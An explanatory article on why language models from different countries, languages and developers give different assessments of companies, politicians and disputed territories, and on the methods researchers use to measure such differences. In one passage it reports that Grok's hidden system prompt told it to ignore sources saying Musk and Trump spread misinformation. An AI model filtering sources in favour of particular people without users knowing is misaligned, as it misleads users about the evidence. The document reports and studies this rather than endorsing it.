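# Why language models trained in different countries, languages and legal systems judge the same company, person or state differently

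## How a language model comes to judge a company, a person or a country

Language models are computer programs that write text in reply to a question, and two of them can give consistently different accounts of the same company, politician or government. In *When LLMs Go Abroad*, Cao, Wang and Yi (2026) asked ChatGPT 4.1, from the American company OpenAI, and DeepSeek R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, for the share prices of nearly 5,000 companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen. They gave both models the same short prompt, with a company's name and ticker symbol and instructions to act as a professional financial analyst, use no current online data, and give the share price on December 31, 2024, to three decimal places. ChatGPT's forecasts were on average about 2.4 yuan higher than DeepSeek's, a gap of roughly an eighth of the average actual price, and they were less accurate.

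The request contained almost no information about the company, so the difference between the two forecasts came from the models themselves or from how they handle a question. The company here is an *entity*, the thing a model judges. The forecast is an *assessment*, anything a model states or implies about an entity, such as a fact, a prediction, a tone or a verdict.

### From training text to an answer

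The first and largest stage of making a model is *pre-training*. A training program has the model repeatedly predict the next word in a huge collection of documents, and after each prediction it adjusts the model's *parameters*, the numbers that determine what the model will write. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example of a sentence that begins "Instead of turning left, she turned". Early in training the model's prediction is close to random, but later it is a word such as "right", "around" or "back". According to OpenAI, the finished model holds no copies of the documents, only parameters that reflect patterns in them.

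A language model learns about a company as a by-product of training, from the words that appear near its name, such as "record profit" in one article and "fined by the regulator" in another. What it learns therefore depends on which articles are in its training text. Wang, Cao and Yi (2026) give an example in the slides for *When LLMs Go Abroad*. China's securities regulator sent a company called Hubei Wuchangyu a letter about improper accounting and misleading annual reports. A search on Baidu, the Chinese search engine, returned numerous articles on the violations, while Google News returned one generic article that mentioned neither the letter nor the violations. A model whose training text resembled the Google News results would have had little chance to learn about the violations.

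Ordinary rules for collecting data also affect what a model is trained on. Much financial journalism is behind paywalls, and OpenAI says it does not intentionally collect pages it knows to be paywalled. It also says website owners can tell its crawler to stay away. OpenAI gets other material through agreements with companies and from users, paid trainers and researchers.

A few developers publish their training data, so researchers can compare the opinions in the documents with those the model expresses. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) does this for three such models, OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. It estimates whether the documents were for, against or neutral on eight policy issues, such as migration and social welfare, and compares this *stance* with that of the models' answers. The correlation was 0.88, where 1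 would be a perfect match, and most of the models showed the pattern straight after pre-training. A correlation across eight issues does not prove that the documents caused the answers. The models are also fairly small and were trained mostly on English text, and the questions concerned policies, not named companies or states. Still, this is more direct evidence than anyone outside the companies behind ChatGPT and DeepSeek can get for those models.

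A model that has only been pre-trained continues documents and does not reliably answer questions. The University of New Mexico's *How language models are trained* (2026) compares how two versions of a small model, Ministral 3 8B, respond to a message from someone who feels overwhelmed with work and wants to know what to do. The earlier version treats the message as text to continue. The later version has gone through *post-training*, further training that shapes how a model answers. *How AI gets its character*, from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes the first stage as building a "document completer" and the second as shaping it into an assistant. Post-training influences how long and how polite the answers are, how readily the model agrees with people, and which requests it refuses. These habits can affect an assessment even when the facts behind it stay the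 same, so a model that has learned to be encouraging may well be encouraging about a failing company.

After training a model, its developer can give it further instructions in a *system prompt*, text placed ahead of the user's question that most users never see. In February 2025, users of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, found that its system prompt contained the instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". According to Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin confirmed the finding, blamed an employee who had not asked for approval, and said that the company had reversed the change. That one line of text changed which sources Grok would use about two named people, without any retraining. Users could catch it because xAI, unlike some other companies,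 makes its system prompts public, as The Independent noted. In July, xAI gave Grok a new instruction to assume that some information from the media is biased (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025).

The user's wording also matters. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the language of a question shifts the political stance of the answer in small but regular ways. The paper's possible explanations include translations that alter the phrasing, cultural assumptions in the training text, and models being better at some languages than others. Context can also change a model's judgment within one language. In *Same Claim, Different Judgment*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark to measure how far a model's verdict on a financial claim moves when the claim stays the same but the scenario around it changes.

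With web search switched on, software fetches pages and adds their text to the prompt, without changing the model's parameters. This can reduce the differences between models. When Cao and colleagues allowed searching, the gap in share-price forecasts shrank by 78 percent. They attribute the remaining gap to the uneven relevance of the pages that search returns. Hidden instructions can also affect the search, and The Decoder (2025) reported that the line about Musk and Trump was among Grok's search instructions.

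Finally, a developer can put *filters* around a model. These are separate programs that inspect the question or the answer and block it or substitute a stock reply. Satisfying a government this way can be hard. ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* describes a Chinese developer who suspected that the authorities might soon suspend Ernie, Baidu's chatbot, because sufficiently thorough content moderation was so difficult to build. A filter doesn't change the model's parameters, so anyone who downloads the model and runs it on their own machine can use it without the developer's filter.

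A model's *training environment* is the set of conditions under which its developer made it, and it has three parts. The first is language, meaning the languages of the training documents and the proportion of each. The second is data sources, which are the newspapers, forums, licensed archives and user conversations that the developer could get and chose to use. The third is law and company policy, which govern what the developer leaves out and what the model must refuse. *Sensitive Prompts and Cultural Contexts* (2025) describes compliance with the content rules as "non-negotiable" for developers in China.

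*Model origin*, the country where the developer is based, is only a rough guide to what shaped a model's judgments. Cao and colleagues cite press reports of allegations that DeepSeek trained partly on ChatGPT's outputs. If the allegations are true, an American model's training indirectly influenced a Chinese model.

### Telling a systematic difference from chance

The same model can answer the same question differently each time. OpenAI explains that a sentence usually has several plausible next words, and the model chooses among them with some randomness. Comparing one answer from ChatGPT with one from DeepSeek therefore shows very little about how the models differ. A difference is *systematic* when it recurs in a predictable direction across many entities and repeated runs.

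To tell a systematic difference between two models from chance, researchers can subtract one model's forecast from the other's for each company. If the models differ only by chance, the results fall on both sides of zero, and their average approaches zero as researchers add companies and runs. The difference is systematic if the average settles at some other value.

Researchers can reduce the randomness by lowering a setting called *temperature*. At zero, the model picks the most likely next word each time. Cao and colleagues set the temperature to zero and asked every question again a week later. For both models, the correlation between old and new answers was above 0.95. This suggests the answers were stable, but a correlation mostly shows that the same companies got the high and low forecasts both times. It would be just as high if every forecast had risen by one yuan.

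Researchers can also leave the randomness in and ask often enough that it averages out, as Ceron and colleagues did. They used 239 political statements from online questionnaires that match voters with parties in seven European countries. Each statement had six versions, including a negation and a reversal of its meaning. They combined each version with 12 instructions and sampled every combination 30 times, for 2,160 answers per statement. A model scores near +1 or −1 if it keeps supporting or opposing a position however it is asked, and near 0 if it wavers.

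Two models can differ systematically without differing in the same direction for every entity. ChatGPT was more optimistic than DeepSeek about Chinese companies on average, but Cao and colleagues estimate that it was slightly less optimistic about companies whose good news had appeared almost entirely in the Chinese press. This reversal is systematic because it follows the news coverage, but nobody could have predicted it from the models' origins alone.

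### Information, alignment and elicitation

Cao and colleagues treat a model as a probability distribution, p(y | x), which gives the probability of each possible output y when the model receives a prompt x. In the share-price study, x is the request with the company's name in it, and y is a number such as 17.250. The distribution depends on the model's parameters, θ, which came from an *information set* I, the text used in training. They attach I to θ as a subscript to show that a different I would have produced different parameters, and so different probabilities for the same y.

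One reason two models might respond differently to the same x is that they have different *information*. For example, the regulator's letter to Hubei Wuchangyu might be in one model's training text but not the other's. Cao and colleagues also count it as a difference in information if the letter was in a model's training text but changed its parameters too little to affect the answer.

They use *alignment* to mean the response habits that a model learned in post-training. (Elsewhere in AI research, the word has the broader sense of getting a system to pursue the goals that people intend.) Two models might have the same facts about a company, but one might answer every business question optimistically. Further training can change how a model uses information without adding any. In *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) took models that rely too heavily on past trends when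 they forecast and trained them further on examples of rational forecasts. This reduced the error by changing how the models turn the data they are given into a prediction.

*Elicitation* is how the prompt draws out an answer. A model might forecast one price when asked a question in English and another when asked it in Mandarin, even though the model itself has not changed.

System prompts and search results are part of x, since both are text added to the user's question. Filters are harder to place in this notation because they can act on y after the model has produced it. A single cause can also enter in more than one place. A law against criticising a country's leader could keep critical articles out of I, lead the developer to train the model to refuse, and also require a filter.

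Zhang (2026), discussing *When LLMs Go Abroad* at a finance forum in Singapore, raised the possibility that ChatGPT has less contact with Chinese users than DeepSeek does. OpenAI lists its users among its sources of training data. Their conversations could supply facts about Chinese companies, but they could equally shape how a model answers, so it is hard to say which kind of influence this would be.

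### Why outsiders have to infer the cause

Outsiders cannot search most models' training data to check whether a piece of information is missing. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on what they make public. Five of the criteria concerned the training data: its size, its mix of languages, its mix of subject areas, whether any third party has access to it, and whether the description would let somebody replicate it. Eight developers met none of the five, including OpenAI, which was scored on its model o3. DeepSeek, scored on R1, met only the criterion on size. Neither company had disclosed how its training text divides between languages, which is one of the first things one would want to know about the share-price forecasts.

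Wan and colleagues see copyright lawsuits as one incentive for secrecy about data, but they think much of the secrecy is a choice, because IBM met all five criteria. Releasing a model's parameters for anyone to download does not reveal which articles it was trained on. DeepSeek and Alibaba both release theirs, yet Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gives them overall scores of only 32 and 26 out of 100. Interconnects' *Character training* describes the part of post-training that gives a model its personality as "dark arts that are largely undocumented".

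Researchers therefore change one thing at a time and compare the answers. If missing information causes the gap between ChatGPT and DeepSeek, adding Chinese news to the prompt should narrow it. If alignment is the cause, a Chinese-sounding name might be enough to trigger the optimism, even when no such company exists. If elicitation is the cause, the gap should change with the language or format of the question. This reasoning, from Cao and colleagues, is sensible, but the tests are all indirect. A page of bad news in the prompt might override a model's optimism just as easily as it supplies missing information. Zhang is uneasy about the invented companies because a model can produce forecasts for them without having any information about them, which suggests that its forecasts may not rest on company-specific information.

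Zhang also asked how other American models would compare with other Chinese ones. A study of one developer from each country cannot separate the effect of the country from the other differences between OpenAI and DeepSeek, including who wrote the example answers for post-training.

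## When a difference is an error, a local answer or a disagreement of value

When two models describe the same company or country differently, the difference proves bias only if both models answered the same question, the question has a single right answer, and the model that got it wrong did so because of bias. Whether these conditions hold depends on the kind of question. The price of a share on a given date is a matter of record. The number to call in an emergency depends on where the caller is. Ownership of Crimea is a contested fact, because Russia and Ukraine both claim it. Whether the contractor Edward Snowden was right to leak secret documents about American surveillance in 2013 is an evaluation, and people who agree on every detail of what he did still disagree about it.

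### Questions with one right answer

If ChatGPT forecasts a share price of 19 yuan and DeepSeek forecasts 17, they can't both be right, and the stock exchange's records will show which was closer. A single wrong forecast isn't evidence of bias, since any forecast can miss. But in Cao and colleagues' study, ChatGPT's forecasts were both higher on average and less accurate, which suggests that they were over-optimistic.

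A politically contentious question can still have an answer that anyone can check. In January 2026 the Policy Genome project published a test of six chatbots, including Claude, DeepSeek and the Russian chatbot Alice, on seven questions tied to Russian disinformation. Euronews (2026) reported that one question was whether the massacre of civilians in the Ukrainian town of Bucha was staged. It was not, although the Kremlin says it was. A model is wrong if it repeats the Kremlin's account or presents the two accounts as equally credible.

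Some questions look checkable but contain an undefined term. On July 21, 2026, Russia Matters asked chatbots from five countries what year the Russia-Ukraine war began. Four answered 2022, and Ukraine's Lapathoniia answered 2014. Both dates are defensible, depending on whether "the war" includes the seizure of Crimea and the earlier fighting in eastern Ukraine.

Other questions have several right answers. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) describes an audit of factual test questions that found one about the founder of the Cinémathèque de Tanger, which had three founders. Two models could name different founders and both be right.

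### Questions whose answer depends on the place

In *Location Not Found*, Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026) studied which country a model assumes when the user doesn't name one. They used 44 questions, such as "What is the legal drinking age?", "When does the fiscal year start?" and "Who was the first minister of defense?" Bilingual annotators translated these into 12 languages: English, Spanish, French, German, Italian, Portuguese, Hebrew, Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese, Korean and Chinese. For each language, they also found the answers for countries with at least a million native speakers. This produced 49 pairings of a language with a place (the United States counts once for English and once for Spanish) and 2,156 answers.

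The researchers put the questions to 32 models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral, with no further instructions. A *model judge*, a language model that rates other models' answers, identified which of the listed answers each response gave. It agreed with human raters on 92 percent of a sample of 80.

Simply counting American answers would be misleading, because some are also correct elsewhere. The drinking age is 21 in Indonesia too. The researchers therefore calculated

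B = P(observed) − P(expected)

where P(observed) is how often a model's responses in a language other than English included the American answer, and P(expected) is how often the correct local answer happens to be the same as the American one. On average the observed figure was 50 percent and the expected figure 26 percent, so B was 0.24. It ranged from about zero for Falcon 3 to 0.42 for Grok 4.

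Much of that gap is not error. In 6.5 percent of responses the model gave the American answer instead of the local one. For example, a model asked in French about the signing of the constitution gave the date for the US constitution. In 17.5 percent the model gave a correct local answer and added the American one. In another 8.7 percent it chose an answer that is right in the United States but in only some of the places that share the language. A model asked in Spanish for the emergency number, for instance, answered 911, which works in Mexico, but Spain's number is 112. Only the replacements are plainly wrong. One of the study's examples of an unnecessary American answer comes from a question in Korean about dialling codes. The model explained that the code depends on the user's location and listed those of Korea, the United States and Japan, which seems reasonable.

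Mor-Lan and colleagues also compared places that share a language. In French, answers for France came up more often than their share of the dataset, and answers for Haiti, Mali and the Democratic Republic of Congo less often. In Spanish, the United States, Spain, Mexico and Argentina did well, while Honduras, Bolivia, Nicaragua and El Salvador did badly. More populous countries tended to get more coverage, with diminishing returns. The researchers call this a regional bias, but their baseline gives Honduras the same weight as Mexico, which has more than ten times as many people. If the only clue is that the user writes in Spanish, a model is most likely to be right if it guesses a large country. It is reasonable to think small countries deserve equal attention anyway, but that is a judgment about fairness that the data can't settle.

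In the study, models gave the American answer more often after instruction tuning, the part of post-training that teaches a model to follow requests, but they treated countries sharing a language more evenly. They also listed more answers per question, and the models with the largest increase in answers had the largest increase in American ones (a correlation of 0.95). Tuning seems to teach a model to be helpful by offering several countries' answers, very often including the American one.

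When the prompt named the place, as in "Locale: Mexico. What is the currency?", an American answer was usually a mistake. Among models that got more than 70 percent of these questions right, the most accurate tended to have the largest share of American answers among their remaining errors. On the ambiguous questions, 18 percent of responses contained no usable answer, and a model that gives fewer usable answers will score as less American. Leaving those responses out changed the ranking of models only moderately.

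Researchers can easily mistake a question whose answer depends on place for a factual one. *A Dual-Layered Evaluation of Geopolitical and Cultural Bias in LLMs* (Kim and Kim, 2025) tested five older models on 70 questions it classes as factual, such as "What is your country's name?" The answers mostly followed the language of the question, which the researchers call "inference bias". But a model has no country, and answering for Korea when asked in Korean is a fair guess at what the user wants.

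### Disputed territories

*INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury et al., 2026), a test of regional knowledge in 91 languages, puts speed limits and disputed historical events in the same category, because both have answers that are fixed within a region but can change between regions. This is practical for sorting exam questions, but it hides whether the regional answers contradict each other. A Greek driver can accept that Turkey has its own speed limits, but accepting Turkey's claim to an island means giving up Greece's claim to it.

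*This Land is {Your, My} Land* (Li, Haider and Callison-Burch, 2023) makes the same point about territorial claims and introduces BorderLines, a dataset for studying them. The dataset has 726 multiple-choice questions in 49 languages, covering 251 disputed territories from a Wikipedia list. Each dispute appears in the claimants' languages and in English. A model asked about Ceuta, a Spanish city on the North African coast, might answer "Spain" in Spanish and "Morocco" in Arabic.

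The researchers say such disputes have no ground truth, so instead of accuracy they measure "concurrence", which is whether the model names the country that Wikipedia lists as in control, where it lists one. GPT-4, then one of the strongest models, named the controlling country 76.9 percent of the time when asked in that country's language and 63.2 percent of the time when asked in another claimant's language. To measure geopolitical bias, the researchers divide the difference by the lower figure, which gives about 22 percent.

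GPT-4's answers about Crimea show why these questions are hard to mark as right or wrong. Asked in Russian whose territory it is, GPT-4 answered "Russia" and noted the international recognition of Ukraine's claim. Asked in Ukrainian, it answered "Ukraine" and noted that the annexation was illegal. The one-word answers contradict each other, but the facts behind them are compatible: Russia has controlled Crimea since 2014, and most states regard it as Ukrainian. The question can mean who controls Crimea, whose claim other states recognise, or who ought to have it. The first two are facts anyone can look up, while the third is a value judgement.

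A written answer can name both the country that controls a territory and the country it is recognised as part of, but a mapmaker has to choose where to draw the border. An engineer writing in The Kyiv Independent objected to a map on Anthropic's website that left Crimea out of Ukraine.

Later work has added sources, newer models and more languages. *Multilingual Retrieval Augmented Generation for Culturally-Sensitive Tasks* (2024) attaches Wikipedia passages to the BorderLines questions and labels each passage by its viewpoint. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 24 political issues. On the seven issues that involved countries with different languages, the models reversed their stance between languages in 36.7 percent of cases.

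In *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, Chupilkin (2026) asked three models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash) how far they agreed with paired statements about the war in Ukraine, including a pair on the legitimacy of each side's claim to Crimea. The models leaned toward Ukraine in all 112 languages, though by different amounts. A score of zero means equal agreement with both sides, which would be correct only if both sides had equally good arguments. Chupilkin notes that the labels "pro-Russian" and "pro-Ukrainian" show which side an argument supports, not whether it is true.

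When the answer to a question is disputed, a benchmark with an answer key must either count one side's answer as correct or leave the question out. The audit in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* found that the key assigned Loaita Cay, one of the Spratly Islands, to Vietnam, although China and the Philippines also claim it. The proposed fix was to delete the question. Inventions claimed by more than one country, such as those in the 21 disputes selected for *Same question, different history* (2026), raise a similar problem.

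In *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, Ko (2026), a member of Taiwan's parliament, asked 17 models ten questions about Taiwan in Chinese and English. Ko openly took a side in the scoring. Answers passed only if they acknowledged Taiwan's sovereignty and self-government, and failed if they called Taiwan a province of China or avoided the subject. GPT-5.2 passed all ten questions in both languages, while DeepSeek R1 failed all ten in both. The ranking might well be reversed if an official in Beijing set the criteria.

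That does not make the two standards equally good. Some of the questions, such as who governs Taiwan, have checkable answers. On sovereignty, Ko argues that Taiwan has its own elected government, army, currency and constitution, and has governed itself since 1949. This is a serious argument, but it relies heavily on effective control, and by that test alone Crimea would belong to Russia. If the test were recognition by other states, Crimea would belong to Ukraine, but Taiwan, which is not a member of the United Nations, would have a weaker claim. Anyone who wants models to call Taiwan sovereign and Crimea Ukrainian therefore needs a further principle, such as the consent of the people governed or a rule against taking land by force. Many people find such principles convincing, but a benchmark that relies on one should state it.

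### Evaluations

Suppose one model answers that Snowden was right because the public deserved to know about the surveillance, and another answers that he was wrong because he broke the law and his promise to keep secrets. Both may have every fact right. Calling either model biased requires a standard, such as the law, majority opinion, or equal space for each side. None of these is neutral. A legal standard favours the government that wrote the law, and a majority standard gives different results in different countries. Developers and critics disagree about what political neutrality would require.

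A reader can still criticise a model's evaluation without knowing the correct verdict. The model may rely on a false claim, such as an invented payment to Snowden. It may also be inconsistent, for example if it praises an American who leaks secrets and condemns a Chinese official who does the same in similar circumstances, without identifying a relevant difference between them. Alali and colleagues found an inconsistency in GPT-5. When asked directly, it answered that democratic aspirations were the main driver of the Arab Spring, the uprisings that began in 2010. When the prompt included a brief counterargument, it answered that they were not. The evidence about the uprisings had not changed, so at least one of the answers was too confident.

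### When models agree

Agreement between models is weaker evidence for a position than it seems. All nine models that Alali and colleagues tested sided with Greece over the Aegean islands when asked directly in English, but GPT-4o-mini sided with Turkey when asked in Turkish. The unanimous result may therefore partly reflect the choice of English rather than the strength of the Greek position.

Agreement between models is better evidence than one model's answer only if the models did not learn that answer from the same source. Models often train on much of the same text, and almost all of the 32 models in *Location Not Found* shared the American default, even though they came from several countries. Models can also have the same gaps in knowledge. Romanou and colleagues found that on 13.6 percent of questions about facts tied to a region, the models they tested did no better as a group than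 guessing, both in the original language and in English. Among countries with many questions, results were worst for Ghana and Nigeria.

### What an answer leaves out

An answer can mislead even if every sentence in it is true. A profile of Hubei Wuchangyu could describe the company's business correctly but omit the regulator's letter about its accounts, and checking each sentence would not reveal the omission.

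*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) compares how Russian and Ukrainian state media cover Crimea. Russian outlets described the bridge over the Kerch Strait through its technical specifications and construction milestones, while Ukrainian outlets described it as a link to illegally annexed territory. Someone who read only the Russian coverage could learn many accurate facts about the bridge without learning why anyone objects to it.

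Every answer leaves out most of what could be said, so the hard part is deciding which omissions matter. *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (2026) counts a missing perspective, group or framing only where including it would be "substantively relevant". The regulator's letter is clearly relevant to an investor. It is more debatable whether a reply about the length of the bridge should mention Crimea's legal status, and two people could disagree without either making a factual mistake.

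Omission is also not a reliable sign of dishonesty. *Reasoning About the Unsaid* (2025) sorts omissions in news into eight types, including missing context, missing viewpoints and silence about who was responsible. Misinformation was less likely than real news to leave out who was to blame or play down a danger, because many false stories depend on blaming someone and emphasizing a danger. Real news was more likely to simplify a complex issue.

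Models acting as judges are poor at noticing what a text leaves out. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) tested models on news previews that mislead by omission, and even the more accurate models often judged subtle cases harmless. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, caught more of these cases but also raised more false alarms.

Sometimes a model misses an error because of its instructions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reproduces the prompt for a model that checked AI-written medical notes against consultation transcripts. The prompt instructed the model not to flag information that was in the transcript but missing from the note, so a missing allergy would not have counted as an error. A revised prompt added clinically significant omissions to the list of errors.

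The transcript shows what the note could have included. No such record exists for a company or a country, so a second model is useful even when neither model has said anything false. Comparing the two profiles exposes the gap if only one model mentions the regulator's letter, but if both omit it, the similarity may falsely reassure the reader.

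## How the differences are measured

To find out whether American and Chinese models treat Chinese companies differently in general, researchers need thousands of answers and a rule for turning each into a number. They have used six main procedures, and the choice affects the result.

### Opinion questionnaires

The simplest method is to give a model a questionnaire written for people. A popular one is the Political Compass Test, a website with 62 statements and four answers to each, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The site converts the answers into two coordinates between −10 and +10, one running from economic left to right and the other from libertarian to authoritarian.

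The site keeps its scoring formula private, so Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, submitted 372 random sets of answers and worked it out from the scores. Only 18 statements affect the economic coordinate, and 43 affect the social one. Changing an economic answer from one extreme to the other moves the coordinate by 1.11 points on average, so a new wording that flips three economic answers this way could move a model's coordinate by more than three points.

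Debevc and colleagues then gave the test to eight models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families. They sampled 300 configurations, varying the language (14 in all), the instructions, the answer format and the order of the options, among other things. They split the variation in a coordinate C into two parts:

Var(C) = E[Var(C | s)] + Var(E[C | s])

The variation in a model's answers has two parts. The first is how undecided the model is when the prompt stays fixed, and the second is how far its average answer moves from one prompt configuration to another. A study that uses a single prompt cannot detect the second part. The phrasing of the instructions, the language and the answer format all shifted the models' political coordinates enough to matter, though most of the models still came out left of centre and libertarian on average.

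Wording matters so much partly because the model has to answer with a single label. Anything that makes the model more likely to choose "A" or the first option changes the recorded opinion, whatever the statement is about. *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* (2026) had models rate their support for tweets and news items from 1 to 5, then repeated the exercise with new wording and a reversed scale. After conversion back to the original scale, the second set of scores differed from the first by an average of 1.05 points for tweets and 0.81 for news. Because the wording and the scale changed together, the experiment can't show which had the larger effect.

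Rewording a prompt does not always change a model's answer. When Alali and colleagues varied their prompts, the stance stayed the same in 118 of the 216 combinations of model and issue. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) asked models to vote on parliamentary motions and reworded the request. Smaller models sometimes switched sides, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini rarely did, and the models' overall political positions remained stable. A questionnaire can therefore support a claim about a model's average leaning over many items and wordings, but it is poor evidence of the model's view on any single item, such as who owns Crimea.

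A result near the centre is also ambiguous. Debevc and colleagues rotated the order of the options, so a model that answers at random, or always picks the first option, averages (0, 0) and looks centrist. They suspect the smallest models landed near the centre for this reason.

Few people ask a chatbot to fill in a questionnaire, and a model might behave differently when it writes freely than when it answers one. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) tests this by presenting the same social media posts by politicians in seven ways. Five are direct questions, for example about agreement or support, and in the other two the model writes a reply or a comment.

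### A description first, a rating second

In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) wanted to measure models' opinions without asking for them directly. They first gave Claude an ordinary request, "Tell me about Edward Snowden." Claude's reply covered the leaks, the criminal charges and Snowden's exile in Russia, and mentioned that some people see him as a hero and others as a traitor. In a new conversation, they presented the reply as something "someone" had written and asked Claude what that person likely thought of Snowden. Claude chose "neutral" from five options ranging from "very negative" to "very positive".

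The study collected ratings of 3,991 politically relevant people from 19 models, using up to six languages per model, and converted the ratings to numbers between 0 and 1. Averages for groups of people, such as human rights advocates, showed that ratings depend on both the prompt language and the developer's region.

Using a new conversation reduced refusals. In trials, models often refused when the researchers asked directly for a moral evaluation, but refused much less when the text seemed to come from a stranger. To choose among 288 possible combinations of wordings and scales, Buyl and colleagues varied one element at a time over two rounds and kept the version with the fewest invalid replies. This is a sensible way to get answers, but the prompt that produces the most ratings may not produce the most accurate ones.

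The method picks up tone and emphasis in an ordinary description, which a questionnaire cannot do. But each model rates its own text, so the score depends on both how the model writes and how it rates writing. Two models could produce the same paragraph about Snowden and rate it differently. Using one outside judge for all the texts would remove this problem, but the scores would then reflect that judge's own leanings.

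A high score also doesn't necessarily show partiality. All the models rated Nicholas Winton "very positive", but any accurate account of how he organised the rescue of Jewish children from Prague before the Second World War will sound admiring. The scores are therefore informative mainly when they differ between models or languages for the same person.

The scale may not mean the same thing in every language. Ratings were higher overall in Arabic and Chinese and lowest in Russian. This could reflect bias, the choice of people to rate, or a politeness convention like the one survey researchers have found among East Asian respondents. Subtracting each language's average would not fix the problem, because the scale has a ceiling. Winton's Chinese score would fall below his scores in the other languages, creating a disagreement where there was none. Buyl and colleagues instead looked for the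 people and groups with the largest differences in either direction.

GPT-4o compared each description with the person's Wikipedia summary in the same language, and the researchers dropped the 14 percent of responses that did not match or that refused to answer. This catches cases where a model has confused two people, but it may also have removed some of the most interesting cases. If a model refuses to discuss certain dissidents, those people are left out of its average, and the model looks more even-handed than it is.

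### Choosing between paired answers

A paired test can show whether a model describes a government more favourably in one language than in another. The researcher asks the model the same question in both languages, translates the answers into one language if necessary, and asks a judge which is more favourable to the government. The judge doesn't have to decide where "neutral" ends and "positive" begins, as they would if they scored each answer separately. If there is no difference, the judge should pick each language about half the time. With 400 independent pairs, each language's share would then usually fall between 45 and 55 percent.

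This test is good at finding small differences that recur, but it doesn't measure their size. A result of 90 percent could mean that nine out of ten answers in one language were propaganda, or that nine out of ten contained one extra polite adjective. It also doesn't measure how hostile or accurate the answers are overall, since both might be hostile or both false.

The order of the answers can also influence the judge, since models choosing from a list tend to favour certain positions. A careful researcher shows the judge each pair in both orders and counts a tie if it picks a different answer the second time. Length is harder to control for, because a longer answer has more room for praise.

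### Realistic writing requests

People often ask chatbots to write things for them, and a model can take a side in an essay unasked. Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2026) built the *IssueBench* test from such requests. They started with 1.77 million opening messages from five collections of real conversations and used GPT-4 to find 32,100 English ones about politics. From these they extracted 212 issues, including AI regulation and the ethics of abortion. They also turned the requests for writing help into templates by replacing the topic with a blank and removing any loaded wording, but they kept the spelling mistakes.

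Each of the 212 issues comes in three versions, such as "capitalism", "capitalism being good" and "capitalism being bad". Combining every version with each of the 3,916 templates gives 2,490,576 prompts. The researchers used 1,000 of the templates in their own experiments on ten models.

A model judge sorts each text into one of six categories:

1. only pro (capitalism is great)
2. mostly pro (good, but with risks)
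3. neutral or ambivalent
4. mostly con
5. only con
6. refusal

Röttger and colleagues count a model as having a clear tendency on an issue if at least half of its texts fall into one category. With the neutral versions, GPT-4o-mini had a clear tendency on 180 of the 212 issues, and on 111 of these it leaned for or against. Some of these leanings are welcome, since few people want a balanced essay on domestic violence. The positive and negative versions test whether a model will write what the user asked for. GPT-4o-mini consistently wrote positively on 167 issues and negatively on 197 when asked to, so criticism was somewhat easier to get than praise.

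This design is strong because no single wording decides the result. But the labels record only a text's stance, so a text labelled neutral can still be false or leave out the most important fact.

The choice of issues also greatly affects how different the models appear. The ten models in *IssueBench* looked nearly identical on average, and they differed most on internet restrictions in China and China's political system. A list with more questions about China would have made the American and Chinese models look less alike.

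In *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, Lim and Röttger (2026) grouped 13,374 news articles by topic and chose 30 issues about China from American outlets and 30 about the United States from Chinese outlets. They combined these issues with 100 *IssueBench* templates and three framings, in English and Chinese, to produce 36,000 prompts per model. They tested GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3, and found that the models' stances varied with both prompt language and model origin.

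In this study's totals, "pro" means in favour of the issue, not the country. The China list includes American restrictions on imports of Chinese drones, so a text that supports this measure against Chinese companies counts as "pro". The United States list includes panda diplomacy and closer ties between China and Russia in opposition to the United States. The totals therefore don't show whether a model favours a country; that requires looking at each issue separately.

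### Jensen-Shannon divergence

Sorting the texts gives a set of percentages for each model and language. Researchers often summarise the gap between two such sets with *Jensen-Shannon divergence*. If p is the share of a category in the first set, q its share in the second, and m the average of the two, then

JSD = ½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m)

where Σ means adding up over the six categories. The result is in bits and runs from 0, when the two sets of percentages are identical, to 1, when they have no category in common. It also has an intuitive meaning. Imagine that somebody picks one of the two sets at random, draws a text from it and reveals only the text's label. The divergence is how much the label tells you, on average, about which set the text came from.

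Lim and Röttger's figures for DeepSeek-V3 on the China-related issues give the following:

| Stance | English (%) | Chinese (%) | Average (%) | Contribution (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, only pro | 10.9 | 30.2 | 20.55 | 0.0340 |
| 2, mostly pro | 5.2 | 7.8 | 6.50 | 0.0019 |
| 3, neutral | 49.4 | 43.4 | 46.40 | 0.0014 |
| 4, mostly con | 23.1 | 11.2 | 17.15 | 0.0152 |
| 5, only con | 11.0 | 3.6 | 7.30 | 0.0142 |
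| Refusal | 0.5 | 3.7 | 2.10 | 0.0099 |

For the first row, the two halves are ½ × 0.109 × log₂(0.109/0.2055) = −0.0499 and ½ × 0.302 × log₂(0.302/0.2055) = 0.0839, which add up to 0.0340. The six contributions sum to 0.0766, or about 0.077 bits.

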